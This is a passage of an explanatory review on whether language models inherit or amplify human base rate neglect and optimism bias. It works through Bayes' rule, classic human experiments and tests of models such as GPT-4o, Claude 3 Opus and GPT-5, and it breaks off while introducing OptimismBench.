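# Do Language Models Inherit or Amplify Human Base Rate Neglect and Optimism Bias?

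## What are the two biases, and what would count as inheriting or amplifying them?

Base rate neglect and optimism bias are two common errors in human judgments of probability. A base rate is how common something is in the relevant group, such as the share of a city's taxis that are blue or the share of a clinic's patients who have a certain disease. Base rate neglect means giving that figure less weight than the rules of probability require when judging a particular case. Optimism bias means rating good outcomes as more likely, or bad ones as less likely, than they are. Psychologists have studied both since the 1970s, mostly with short written problems and questionnaires.

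Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting text, most of it written by people. Their developers then train them further, partly to give answers that people like. Either step could leave a model with human errors of judgment, and people now ask these models for forecasts, diagnoses and project estimates. Testing whether a model shares an error requires a correct answer to compare with the model's. For base rate problems, Bayes' rule gives that answer.

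### Bayes' rule and the taxi problem

Bayes' rule gives the probability a person should hold after learning something new. It is easiest to use with odds, the ratio of the chance that a claim is true to the chance that it is false (a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1). In that form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The posterior odds are the odds that the claim is true, given the evidence.

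The standard exercise is the taxi problem, which *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) presents roughly as follows. A cab causes a hit-and-run accident at night in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue. When the court tests him in the same conditions, he names each color correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was blue?

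The prior odds that the cab was blue are 15 to 85, and the likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, or 4. Multiplying them gives odds of 60 to 85, or 12 to 17, which is a probability of 12/29, or 41%. Counting cabs gives the same result. If the witness watched 100 typical cabs go by, he would call 12 of the 15 blue ones and 17 of the 85 green ones blue, so 12 of his 29 reports of a blue cab would be right. The cab was therefore probably green, even though the witness said it was blue.

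Across many versions of the problem, the median and most common answer was 80%. This equals the witness's reliability and ignores the difference in size between the two fleets. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, swapped the colors and found that 36% of people answered exactly 80%, while only about 10% gave an answer near 41%. People do know how to use a base rate, since almost everyone answered 15% when Tversky and Kahneman left out the witness.

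Professional training only partly protects people from base rate neglect. Tversky and Kahneman also describe a 1978 study in which Casscells and colleagues told 60 doctors and senior medical students at Harvard about a disease that one person in 1,000 has, and a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. They asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. Almost half said 95%. The right answer is about 2%, assuming the test never misses a real case, and 11 of the 60 gave it.

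### The lawyer-engineer experiment and prior weight

The taxi problem gives the strength of the evidence as a number, but usually there is no such number, and nobody can say what the correct answer is. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) avoided this difficulty in *On the Psychology of Prediction* with an experiment that researchers have since repeated on language models.

Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 people that the numbers were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and gave the probability that each man was an engineer (or, on half the forms, a lawyer). One of them, Jack, is conservative and careful, has no interest in politics, and likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Both groups read the same description,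 so the likelihood ratio should be the same for both and cancels when we divide the high-engineer group's odds by the low-engineer group's. That leaves the ratio of the prior odds, 70/30 divided by 30/70, which is about 5.44. If the low-engineer group gives Jack a 50% chance of being an engineer, the high-engineer group should give him about an 84% chance.

The actual difference was small. Averaged over the five descriptions, the low-engineer group said 50% and the high-engineer group 55%. One description, of a man named Dick, contained nothing relevant: he was 30, married, able, motivated and well liked. The sensible response was therefore the base rate, 30% or 70% depending on the group, but both groups gave a median of 50%. When the question included no description, the medians were exactly 30% and 70%, so even an uninformative description was enough to make people neglect the base rate.

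To compare judges with one another, and people with machines, it helps to turn this into a number. Taking logarithms makes the multiplication in Bayes' rule an addition, and a judge who departs from the rule can then have a separate weight for each part:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

The coefficient a is the prior weight, the power to which a judge in effect raises the prior odds. Under Bayes' rule, a and b are both 1. A prior weight of 0 is complete neglect, and a weight between 0 and 1 is partial neglect. If b is below 1, the judge moves too little on the evidence, which psychologists call conservatism.

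Someone who answers 80% to the taxi problem has a prior weight of 0, if b is 1. The answers about Dick also give 0, and the answers with no description give 1. The averages of 50% and 55% across the five descriptions give about 0.12. This figure is rough because it treats an average over different descriptions as one judgment, but it is much nearer to 0 than to 1.

Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, model people who give the prior too little weight. In this model, people overreact to the latest evidence, yet their beliefs are too moderate on average, and they can even lose confidence in a hypothesis after seeing evidence for it. Suppose the prior odds are 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, and the new evidence favors the hypothesis by 2 to 1. Bayes' rule gives 18 to 1, or 95%. A judge with a prior weight of 0.5 takes the square root of 9 and doubles it to get 6 to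 1, or 86%, which is below the original 90% even though the evidence supported the hypothesis.

A single answer cannot reveal both a and b, because a cautious answer may come from a strong prior or from a weak response to the evidence. To separate the two, Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, collected more than one number per person. They had 107 people draw a histogram of how many chips in a bag might be red, showed them five chips, four of them red, and had them draw the histogram again. They then estimated how much each person's first drawing influenced the second. (Their measure blends the person's prior with a flat one, where the equation above raises it to a power, but in both, 0 means ignoring the prior and 1 means using it fully.) Most people behaved almost as if they had never drawn the first histogram. They were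 also moderately conservative, and the two errors did not appear to be linked within a person.

### How large is base rate neglect, and how irrational?

These results give no single figure for human base rate neglect because the size of the error depends heavily on how the problem presents the base rate. Howe and colleagues found less neglect when they told people the prior than when they left people to supply their own. Tversky and Kahneman changed one line of the taxi problem so that the two companies were the same size but green cabs caused 85% of the accidents. The correct answer was still 41%, but the median answer fell from 80% to 60%, which corresponds to a prior weight of about 0.57. They argue that people use a base rate when it suggests a cause, here that the green company's drivers are reckless, and ignore it when it is a bare count. In a 1977 study by Icek Ajzen that they cite,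 an exam's pass rate moved people's estimates of one student's chances by 34 points when it implied that the exam was easy or hard, but by only 12 points when it merely reflected whom an interviewer had picked.

Bar-Hillel's broader explanation is that people rank pieces of information by how relevant they seem and ignore those that seem less relevant. She cites an experiment in which Lyon and Slovic gave people three written arguments about the taxi problem, including the correct one, that both facts matter. Half chose the argument that only the witness matters. In another version of the problem, she kept the numbers the same but replaced the witness with a weaker clue, an intercom common in one company's cabs and rare in the other's. The median answer was 48%, not far from correct.

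The Harvard problem becomes much easier when it is stated in natural frequencies, or counts of people. Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive. About 50 of the other 999 also test positive, so about one positive result in 51 is a real case. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported in 1995 that many more people reach the Bayesian answer when such problems are given as counts, and critics of the view that people are irrational have relied on that result ever since. If rewording a problem removes much of an error, the notation causes part of it. But forecasts, test reports and news stories often use percentages, so the error matters in practice whatever its source.

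A fair comparison between people and language models has to give both the same wording, and even that may not be enough. Tversky and Kahneman note that people use base rates more when they see several problems with different base rates, which draws their attention to the number that changes. A model given each question in a new conversation doesn't get that hint. Averages can also mislead. A mean prior weight of 0.5 may describe a group in which everyone gives the base rate a weight of 0.5, or one in which half ignore the base rate and half consider nothing else.

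### Optimism bias and the planning fallacy

With optimism bias, the direction of the error depends on what the judge would like to happen, which is not true of base rate neglect. In the cab problem, for example, people who neglect the base rate overestimate the probability that the cab was blue, even though nobody in the problem wants it to be blue.

Neil Weinstein's *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980) set the pattern for studies of optimism bias. He asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates' chances. Some events were desirable, such as owning a home or living past 80, and others were undesirable, such as lung cancer or a heart attack before 40. Overall, the students rated their chances above average for the good events and below average for the bad ones. Any one student might have been right, but the group was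 too optimistic, because accurate differences would have canceled out across the class.

It is less certain than it once seemed that this shows optimism. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: A cautionary note* (2011), Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed that unbiased answers can produce the same pattern for purely statistical reasons. In a constructed example, 90 of 100 people have a 1% risk of some disease and the other 10 have a 41% risk, so the average risk is 5%. Everyone knows their own risk and marks it on a scale from −3 (much lower than average) to +3 (much higher). The 90 mark −1 and the 10 mark +3, the maximum, so the average mark is −0.6. This makes the group look optimistic even though everyone judged their own risk correctly.

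Measured optimism also depends on which events people are asked about. In *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)* (2004), Justin Kruger and Jeremy Burrus found that people were optimistic about common good events and rare bad ones, but pessimistic about rare good events and common bad ones. Their subjects thought common events especially likely to happen to them and rare events especially unlikely, whether or not they wanted them. A questionnaire full of rare disasters will therefore almost always show optimism. Testing a language model with a list of rare diseases and bankruptcies has the same problem. It is safer to vary the desirability and frequency of the events independently, and to compare the stated probabilities with what actually happened.

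The planning fallacy is the habit of underestimating the time or cost of one's own task despite knowing that similar tasks overran. It is easier to check against reality because tasks end on a date. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) telephoned 37 psychology students who were finishing an honors thesis and asked when they would hand it in. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had predicted. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met their own worst-case dates. If anything, the averages understate the delays, since they exclude four students who had still not finished when the records closed two semesters later.

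The forecasts were informative, since students who predicted a longer wait tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between prediction and result. A forecaster can rank cases correctly and still err in the same direction on all of them.

Buehler and colleagues connect this error to base rate neglect. A student's earlier projects are a base rate for the next one, and in a classroom survey students said they had finished about two thirds of past projects later than expected. People who were recorded thinking aloud talked mostly about their plans for the task ahead. The optimism disappeared in a later experiment when the researchers told people to connect their past experience with their prediction, and it reversed when people estimated how long someone else would take. This last result makes it unclear whether to expect the same optimism from language models, because a model may be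 estimating its own work or the user's, and people were optimistic only about their own.

A low estimate can also be deliberate. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, distinguishes optimism, which is sincere, from strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate distortion of figures to get a project approved. He quotes a consultant who asked an engineer why cost estimates were always low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Flyvbjerg and Kahneman agreed that both occur, and that misrepresentation tends to dominate when the stakes and political pressure are high. Models learn from the written record of human planning, which contains plenty of both.

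### Errors that look like optimism

Two measures help distinguish optimism from related biases. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, they happen 70% of the time. Signed error is the average forecast minus the actual frequency. If forecasts average 60% and half the events occur, the signed error is +10 percentage points.

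Imagine a set of yes-or-no questions, each with a good outcome and an opposite bad one, where the good outcome happens half the time. An optimist gives the good outcomes an average probability of 60% and the bad ones 40%. The signed error is therefore +10 percentage points for good outcomes and −10 for bad ones. Optimism bias is identified by this change of sign between desirable and undesirable outcomes.

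Overconfidence means stating more certainty, or expecting more success, than results justify. If a forecaster gives half of a set of good outcomes a 90% chance and the other half a 10% chance, but 75% of the first group and 25% of the second come true, the forecasts are poorly calibrated because each is too extreme. They aren't optimistic, because the average forecast and the actual frequency are both 50%, which makes the signed error zero. Overconfidence and optimism can overlap when people predict their own performance. A student who expects to get 80 answers right out of 100 and gets 65 is overconfident, and also optimistic if she wants to pass.

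Overclaiming means giving an outcome and its opposite probabilities that add up to more than 100%, regardless of which is desirable. For example, a judge might give a 60% chance that a firm will make a profit and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it won't, for a total of 120%. A tester who asks only the first question will report optimism, and one who asks only the second will report pessimism, so both questions are needed. Kahneman and Tversky asked both in 1973. Half of their forms asked for the probability that the person described was an engineer, and half for the probability that he was a lawyer. The medians added up to about 100% for each description, so any error in those judgments wasn't overclaiming.

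### How a language model gets its habits

A language model acquires its behavior in stages. In pretraining, it reads a huge amount of text and adjusts its internal parameters to better predict the next piece. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text fluently, but it may respond to a question with more questions, as if continuing an exam. All later training is called post-training. Instruction tuning trains the model to answer requests by showing it examples with good responses. In preference tuning, people or other AI models compare answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems and programming. The model tries many solutions, and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones.

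Each stage of training could plausibly strengthen or weaken the biases. Pretraining text contains rosy business plans and people who believed the witness in the taxi problem, but also actuarial tables, reports of projects that ran late, and statistics textbooks that work through the problem. Raters may favor encouraging answers or accurate ones. Training on problems with checkable answers might teach a model to do the Bayesian calculation but do little for questions that don't involve one. Reasoning about training cannot settle the question, so we need evidence from the models' behavior.

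### What "inherit" and "amplify" mean

A model inherits a bias if it acquires the bias in pretraining because human text contains it. To show this, researchers need to find the bias in a base model, before any post-training, but finding it there isn't proof. A base model might answer the taxi problem poorly because it multiplies badly, or perfectly because it has seen the solution in print, so new numbers and new stories make better tests. To show that the text caused the bias, researchers also need evidence that changing the text changes the bias. The cleanest experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary text and one on text with the biased judgments removed or corrected, and compare them. Resemblance to human answers is weaker evidence, since a model and a person can make the same mistake for different reasons.

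"Amplify" has three senses in discussions of AI, and they call for different comparisons.

A model amplifies a bias relative to people if it shows the bias more strongly than they do. Testing this requires a direct comparison using the same questions, wording and measure. If people have a prior weight of 0.5 on some set of problems and a model has 0.2, the model amplifies base rate neglect in this sense. A model with a prior weight of 0.8 has a milder bias than people do.

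Post-training amplifies a bias if the model shows more of it afterward than before. Testing this requires no human baseline, only the same model before and after a given stage. Ideally, the test also includes checkpoints in between, so that an effect of preference tuning isn't attributed to instruction tuning. A base model may need a different prompt from its chat version to answer at all, and that difference alone can change the measured bias.

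A model amplifies a bias in its users if their judgments become more biased when they work with it. To show this, researchers have to randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then measure the prior weight or signed error of their final judgments. Testing only the model can't show whether it amplifies its users' bias.

A model can fit one of these descriptions but not another. Suppose post-training lowers a model's prior weight from 0.9 to 0.7, while people's prior weight on the same problems is 0.4. Post-training has amplified the model's base rate neglect, but the model still neglects base rates less than people do. Its users might do better by following it. But if they rely on it only when it agrees with their hunch about a case, they might end up with a lower prior weight than they started with.

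## Do language models use base rates?

Language models from 2024 used base rates well on some kinds of questions and badly on others. The strongest models nearly always solved the taxi problem when the question stated every number. When the same models had to judge a person from a short description, most gave a stated base rate little weight. When one of them had to recall a base rate while judging a case, it gave a figure several times too high.

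### Problems that state every number

Early language models made elementary mistakes with probability. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) review that work in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. They report that OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 often committed the conjunction fallacy and sometimes did worse than people, while GPT-4, released in 2023, made fewer such errors. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known example, people consistently judge that Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice, is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

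Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Real Linda Please Stand up...to Large Language Models?*, collected 202 questions about six related kinds of error, including base rate neglect, in a test called REHEAT. They took 49 questions from the psychology literature and wrote 153 new ones that kept the logic but changed the story. GPT-3.5 answered 34.7% correctly, GPT-4 31.2%, Meta's Llama 2 27.2% and Google's PaLM 2 14.8%. The models did well on bare statistical questions about the same principles, so they had learned the principles but failed to apply them to the stories. These totals are a poor measure of base rate neglect because they combine all six kinds of error, and most of the models did worse on conjunctions and similar questions than on base rates. The scoring was also strict, since a ranking question counted as correct only if the model put the options in exactly the right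 order.

By the summer of 2024 the best models could solve the taxi problem reliably. In *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li and Rui (2024) gave 15 models a test of 16 probability problems and asked each question at least 100 times. In their version of the taxi problem, a witness says an attacker was at least 185 cm tall. The numbers are the same as in the original, so the answer is still 41%. Li and Rui accepted anything between 40% and 43%.

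The five strongest models were right 96% of the time on average. These were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, and Mistral Large. A middle group of cheaper models scored 67%, and a group of small or older ones scored 11%. GPT-3.5 scored 2%. Li and Rui put human accuracy in earlier experiments below 35%.

Models can answer this test wrongly for reasons other than base rate neglect. Li and Rui found that the weaker models often made arithmetic errors or misunderstood the question. An answer of 30% also reflects a different mistake from an answer of 80%, but the scores count only right answers, so they don't distinguish between kinds of error.

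In one test, language models did worse on a kind of question that people answer more accurately. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects came closer to the right answer when the base rate suggested a cause, such as green cabs causing 85% of the accidents. Li and Rui's equivalent question says that tall and short people are equally common but that 85% of attackers in such cases are short. The correct answer is still 41%, but the strongest models' accuracy fell from 96% to 75%. They may have used the even split in the population as the base rate, which gives 80%, but the published scores don't include the wrong answers.

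Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found a similar advantage for stronger models across a wider range of problems. They put ten classic questions about beliefs to twelve models, 100 times each, and sorted the answers into rational, human-like (the usual human mistake) and other. One question asks whether a hospital with 15 births a day or one with 45 will have more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys. The smaller hospital will, because small samples vary more. Most answers were rational on all ten questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, eight each for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, five each for Meta's Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash (a smaller version of 1.5 Pro), and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. Across the four companies' models, a newer large model was about 41 percentage points more likely to answer rationally than an older one, and a large model about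 24 points more likely than a smaller one of the same generation.

This paper is recent, but its models date from 2022 to 2024, so it provides evidence about how belief errors changed over those years but not about whether the trend continued.

### Have the models memorized the answers?

The taxi problem has been in print for decades, usually with its solution, and it probably appears many times in language models' training data. A model could therefore give the right answer from memory. Li and Rui changed the setting or the numbers in most of their structured problems to guard against this. But their attacker problem keeps the taxi problem's figures of 85%, 15% and 80%, so a model could still repeat the published answer of 41%.

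Another of Li and Rui's questions adds a second witness, who is right 70% of the time and says the attacker was shorter than 185 cm. This multiplies the odds after the first witness, 60 to 85, by 30/70, which gives about 0.30 to 1, or a probability of 23%. Li and Rui's answer key mistakenly gives 41% here too, so the "accuracy" they report for this question is how often each model gave that wrong answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave it 82% of the time, GPT-4o 33% and Claude 3 Opus 20%.

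Gemini could have been repeating a remembered answer, but it could also have done the calculation and ignored the second witness. Memory is an even less likely explanation for the other two models, which usually gave other answers. Li and Rui also removed the witness altogether and gave two base rates, 15% for the city and 20% for the neighborhood where the attack took place. The strongest models gave the more specific figure, 20%, in 94% of their answers. A model that had only learned to associate these stories with 41% would have failed this test.

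A milder form of the objection is harder to rule out. Li and Rui suggest that models learn from worked exercises to recognize the form of a probability problem, and then follow the usual steps with new numbers. Students do much the same, which is fine when the exercise is recognizable, but everyday problems rarely state how accurate a witness is. A question that leaves out the strength of the evidence is a better test of whether a model gives base rates their proper weight, because the model can't just put the numbers into a formula.

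### Problems that state only the base rate

Li and Rui's "semi-structured test" adapts the lawyer-engineer experiment. They told the model that psychologists had described 100 successful professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities, or the reverse. They then gave it one description, supposedly drawn at random, of a man named Jason, and asked for the probability that he is a computer scientist. They asked each version 300 times, and the model had no memory of earlier questions.

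As in the original experiment, the two versions differ only in the prior odds, which are 1 to 3 in one and 3 to 1 in the other. Raising the base rate from 25% to 75% should therefore multiply the posterior odds by 9, whatever the description.

One description contains nothing relevant and is almost a copy of Kahneman and Tversky's description of Dick. For this description, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B answered with the exact base rates, 75% and 25%, which gives a ratio of 9. Claude 3 Opus was very close at 8.86. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratio was 6.36 and Mistral Large's was 3.

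A second description fits the stereotype of a computer scientist. This Jason is 45, conservative and careful, and enjoys coding, mathematical puzzles and jogging. GPT-4o gave him a 74% chance of being a computer scientist when 25 of the 100 professors were computer scientists, and a 78% chance when 75 were. The odds rose by a factor of 1.25 between the two answers. If 74% was right for the lower base rate, the second answer should have been about 96%, and if 78% was right for the higher one, the first should have been about 28%.

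These ratios convert directly into prior weights. With a prior weight of a, the posterior odds differ by a factor of 9 to the power a, which gives:

a = log(ratio of posterior odds) ÷ log 9

For GPT-4o, the result is log 1.25 ÷ log 9, or about 0.10. The table shows the same calculation for all six models and all three descriptions. The third description presents Jason as creative, emotional and fond of travel and reading, to suggest a humanities professor. For people, the divisor is log 5.44 because they were given base rates of 70% and 30%.

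| Judge | Nothing relevant | Fits a computer scientist | Fits a humanities professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| People (pooled from other studies) | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Four of the six models gave the base rate its full weight when they had no other information, so they could clearly process the number, but they almost ignored it when the description resembled a stereotype. This fits Bar-Hillel's account of the human error, in which people ignore the information that seems less relevant. GPT-4o could also do the arithmetic, since its ratios came out close to 9 when Li and Rui changed only "indicate your probability" to "compute your probability".

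People neglected the base rate about equally with all three kinds of description. They did worse than most of the models on the uninformative description and better on the other two, though Gemini 1.5 Pro nearly tied with them on the computer scientist. Taken at face value, the results in the table show that most of these models amplified base rate neglect relative to people when a stereotype was present.

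The human row is too weak to settle this because Li and Rui didn't give the Jason questions to people. They combined figures from Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 experiment and later replications, in which people read other descriptions. The choice of studies matters a great deal, since the 1973 averages alone give a human prior weight of about 0.12. Against that figure, GPT-4o neglected the base rate in the computer scientist question about as much as people did, and Gemini 1.5 Pro neglected it much less. A proper comparison would give people and models the same descriptions and the same 75/25 split.

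### Why did some models pass a nearly identical test?

Bini and colleagues tested base rate use with the original lawyer-engineer problem, including the 1973 description of Jack. Like the Jason test, it gives base rates but no likelihoods. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B had prior weights of 0.08 and 0.19 for the stereotyped computer scientist, but Bini and colleagues classed all of both models' answers to the lawyer-engineer problem as rational, along with all of Gemini 1.5 Pro's. They classed none of Claude 3 Opus's answers as rational, although it had the second-highest prior weight for the computer scientist. It gave the usual human answer 10% of the time and some other answer 90% of the time.

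The most likely explanation is the layout of the question. Bini and colleagues put both versions in a single prompt, so the model read the text about Jack with 70 engineers and then the same text with 30. They told it to treat the two scenarios as completely separate, but showing them together still reveals that only the number changed. This hint also helps people, and Li and Rui did not give it to their models.

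Jack's description is also famous, while Jason's was new, so memory may have helped the model with Jack's. The label "rational" is hard to interpret because, without likelihoods, Bayes' rule fixes only the ratio of the odds in the two versions, and many pairs of answers have that ratio. The share of rational answers doesn't measure how far the model's answers moved between the two versions, so a score of 100% is not the same as a prior weight of 1.

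The Jason test is the more realistic of the two for chatbot users. They normally ask about one case, once, and don't repeat the question with a different base rate to see whether the answer changes.

### Forecasts from a chart

Another of Bini and colleagues' experiments tested a related error without any stereotype. They showed models a chart of 40 past values of a random series and asked them to forecast later ones. Each value in such a series equals the long-run average, plus a fixed share of the previous value's distance from that average, plus random noise. If the share is 0.2 and the latest value is 50 points above average, the best forecast for the next value is 10 points above average. A forecaster who predicts 30 points above average is giving too much weight to the latest observation and too little to the average, much like giving too much weight to a vivid description and too little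 to the base rate.

People make this error most when the true share is small. The smaller models Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o made it too. (Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4.) The larger GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to correct about the next value, but when forecasting five steps ahead, they also expected the latest movement to last too long.

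In one version, the researchers told the models the general formula behind the series, and the larger models' forecasts of the next value became more biased. The same information had made no difference to people in the original study. So when the larger models forecast well from the chart, they weren't doing a calculation that the formula would help.

### Problems that state nothing

Most questions don't include a base rate. Someone who asks whether a new restaurant will survive rarely says what share of new restaurants survive, so a model has to supply that figure, judge the strength of the evidence about this restaurant, and combine the two.

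In their "unstructured test", Li and Rui asked five models about Adam, a graduate student in the United States in 2021. Adam is quiet and intelligent, likes puzzles, is curious about plants and has a deep love for animals. In separate questions, the models estimated what share of graduate students were in each of three fields, how closely Adam resembled a typical student in each field, and how likely he was to be in it. Agricultural and veterinary science was the best match for the description and by far the smallest of the three fields.

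GPT-4o estimated that 2% to 4% of graduate students were in agricultural and veterinary science, depending on which other fields the question named. When asked how likely Adam was to be in each of three named fields, it gave agricultural and veterinary science 62%, computer science 24% and business 9%. The other four models gave agricultural and veterinary science between 53% and 65%. GPT-4o's probabilities left 5% for all other subjects, which by its own estimates had 63% of the students.

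Li and Rui also report that the models' probabilities rose with their similarity ratings and fell as the base rate rose. For GPT-4o, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.95. These figures are less impressive than they look because the data repeat the same three fields, which Li and Rui had picked so that the rarest was also the best match. Any judge who gave real weight to Adam's love of animals would show some of this pattern.

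How much the models neglected the base rate depends on how strong the evidence was. To go from a base rate of 4% to a probability of 62%, the description would have to be about 39 times as likely for a student of agricultural and veterinary science as for other students. Li and Rui argue that it was hardly evidence at all, because the models' own estimates of the likelihoods gave ratios close to 1. But the question they used to get these estimates was confusing. It asked for the probability "that the personality sketch was about Adam" if he was in a given field. GPT-4o's answer was about 74% even for students in other fields, which is too high to be the chance that such a student fits a detailed portrait of an animal lover, so the ratios near 1 are unreliable. The description surely favors veterinary science, but a factor of 39 still seems too high for a sketch that otherwise mentions puzzles,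 intelligence and respect for hard work, though nobody has measured the true figure.

Li and Rui also tried to make GPT-4o use Bayes' rule by rewording the question four times, each time more explicitly. Only the last wording, which told the model to state the base rate and the likelihoods before combining them, produced a step-by-step calculation. In that calculation, GPT-4o used a base rate of 10% to 30% for agricultural and veterinary science, although it had estimated 2% to 4% when asked only for the base rate. Its final probabilities fell, but only to between 26% and 42%.

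Starting from 20% instead of 3% makes the prior odds eight times too high, and correct arithmetic afterward won't fix that. This differs from a low prior weight because the model does use a base rate, but the wrong one. One plausible cause is that the description of Adam, which was in the prompt when the model recalled the figure, pulled it upward. If so, it is safer to look up the base rate, or at least to ask the model for it first in a separate conversation that doesn't mention Adam.

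### Gender base rates and the charge of hypocrisy

Language models sometimes use base rates that the question doesn't supply. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman who work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. With no other information, GPT-4o typically put the chance that the man was the doctor at 73%, and Claude at 67%. Both estimates drew on what the models had learned about the two professions.

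The models then learned that one of the two, the man in some sessions and the woman in others, had recently performed surgery. They sharply raised their probability that this person was the doctor, as Bayes' rule requires. But this part of the experiment is a weak test of how much weight the models give to base rates. In at least 99% of sessions, they estimated that no nurses perform surgery. Given that estimate, the right answer is 100% whatever the base rate, so a model that ignored the base rate would have done just as well.

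A later experiment added a moral judgment. The models first worked through a similar problem about a pilot and a flight attendant. After some unrelated questions, they were told that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" considered the man more likely to be a doctor. The models rated this opinion from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice. The median human ratings were 3 to 4, where 4 is neutral. GPT-4o's median was 2 on every scale, and Claude's was 1.

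In a smaller study, the models could share imaginary money with Person X. Claude gave nothing to a Person X who thought the man was more likely to be a doctor, and 15 cents to one who thought the two were equally likely. GPT-4o gave about the same amount to both. Vitali and Banaji call it "Bayesian hypocrisy" that the models used gender base rates themselves and then condemned someone else for doing so. They conclude that the models show this hypocrisy more strongly than people do.

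The models' own estimates weaken this criticism. Suppose a man on the hospital's staff has a 75% chance of being a doctor and a woman has a 25% chance, and surgery is 50 times as common among doctors as among nurses. A man who has performed surgery then has a 99% chance of being a doctor, and a woman who has done so has a 94% chance, so Person X is right by a small margin. But if nurses never perform surgery, which was the models' estimate in the hospital experiment, both people are certainly doctors and Person X is wrong. Given that estimate, a model can use gender to guess who the doctor is before the surgery is mentioned, and reject Person X's claim afterward, without contradicting itself. The criticism fits the human participants better, because they allowed that some nurses perform surgery.

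This defense accounts for the low accuracy ratings, but not for why Claude gave the lowest fairness score every time, or why both models rated Person X just as harshly when the job was butcher, firefighter or construction worker, where people were more lenient. The models' ratings look more like a learned reaction to claims about gender than a judgment about the evidence. So a model's opinion of an argument from base rates may be a poor guide to whether it would use those base rates in its own estimate.

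### GPT-5 and the rules of probability

Imannezhad and colleagues tested GPT-5, a newer model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that works through a problem before it answers. They repeated an earlier study in which Americans had estimated, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win particular states and combinations of states. For each of 553 people from that study, they told GPT-5 to answer as someone of the same age, sex, education and home state, which produced 43,134 estimates.

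GPT-5 was far more consistent than the people. It committed the conjunction fallacy in 18.8% of the judgments where that was possible, compared with 58.5% for people. In nearly all its errors, it rated the combination above only one of its two parts, while people often rated it above both. GPT-5 also showed virtually no overclaiming. Its probabilities for Trump and for Biden winning the same state added up to 100% almost every time, while the human totals missed 100% by 25 percentage points on average. The procedure made this easier for the model, because the questions about single states came first and GPT-5 could always see its last seven answers. But the people also had these questions together in one block and still contradicted themselves.

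Giving consistent probabilities doesn't require using base rates. In the taxi problem, someone who gives the blue cab an 80% chance and the green cab 20% obeys every rule that Imannezhad and colleagues checked, but has a prior weight of 0. GPT-5's results show that a 2025 model made fewer of the elementary errors for which GPT-3 was known, but they don't give its prior weight. The Jason test doesn't provide one either, since Li and Rui ran it in July 2024 and its figures apply only to the models of that time. Repeating it on a current model would take two prompts that differ only in one pair of numbers, sent in separate conversations.

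## Do models rate good outcomes as too likely?

The largest test of optimism in language models, from July 2026, classified 14 of 16 models as optimistic. But its score measures overclaiming, and would stay the same if every good outcome in the test became a bad one. Smaller experiments that distinguish good outcomes from bad ones have found optimism only in particular situations, such as when a model forecasts how a person will do or plays a character who wants to win. Most of those experiments used models from 2023 to 2025.

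### How OptimismBench works

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) uses 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, work projects, business, health habits and public policy. In one, a student has attended most classes and reviewed the material for a final exam, but some topics still feel less familiar than others. In another, a clothing store owner who has never sold online considers opening an online store. None of the scenarios states a base rate, and a reasonable estimate could lie anywhere between 20% and 80%.

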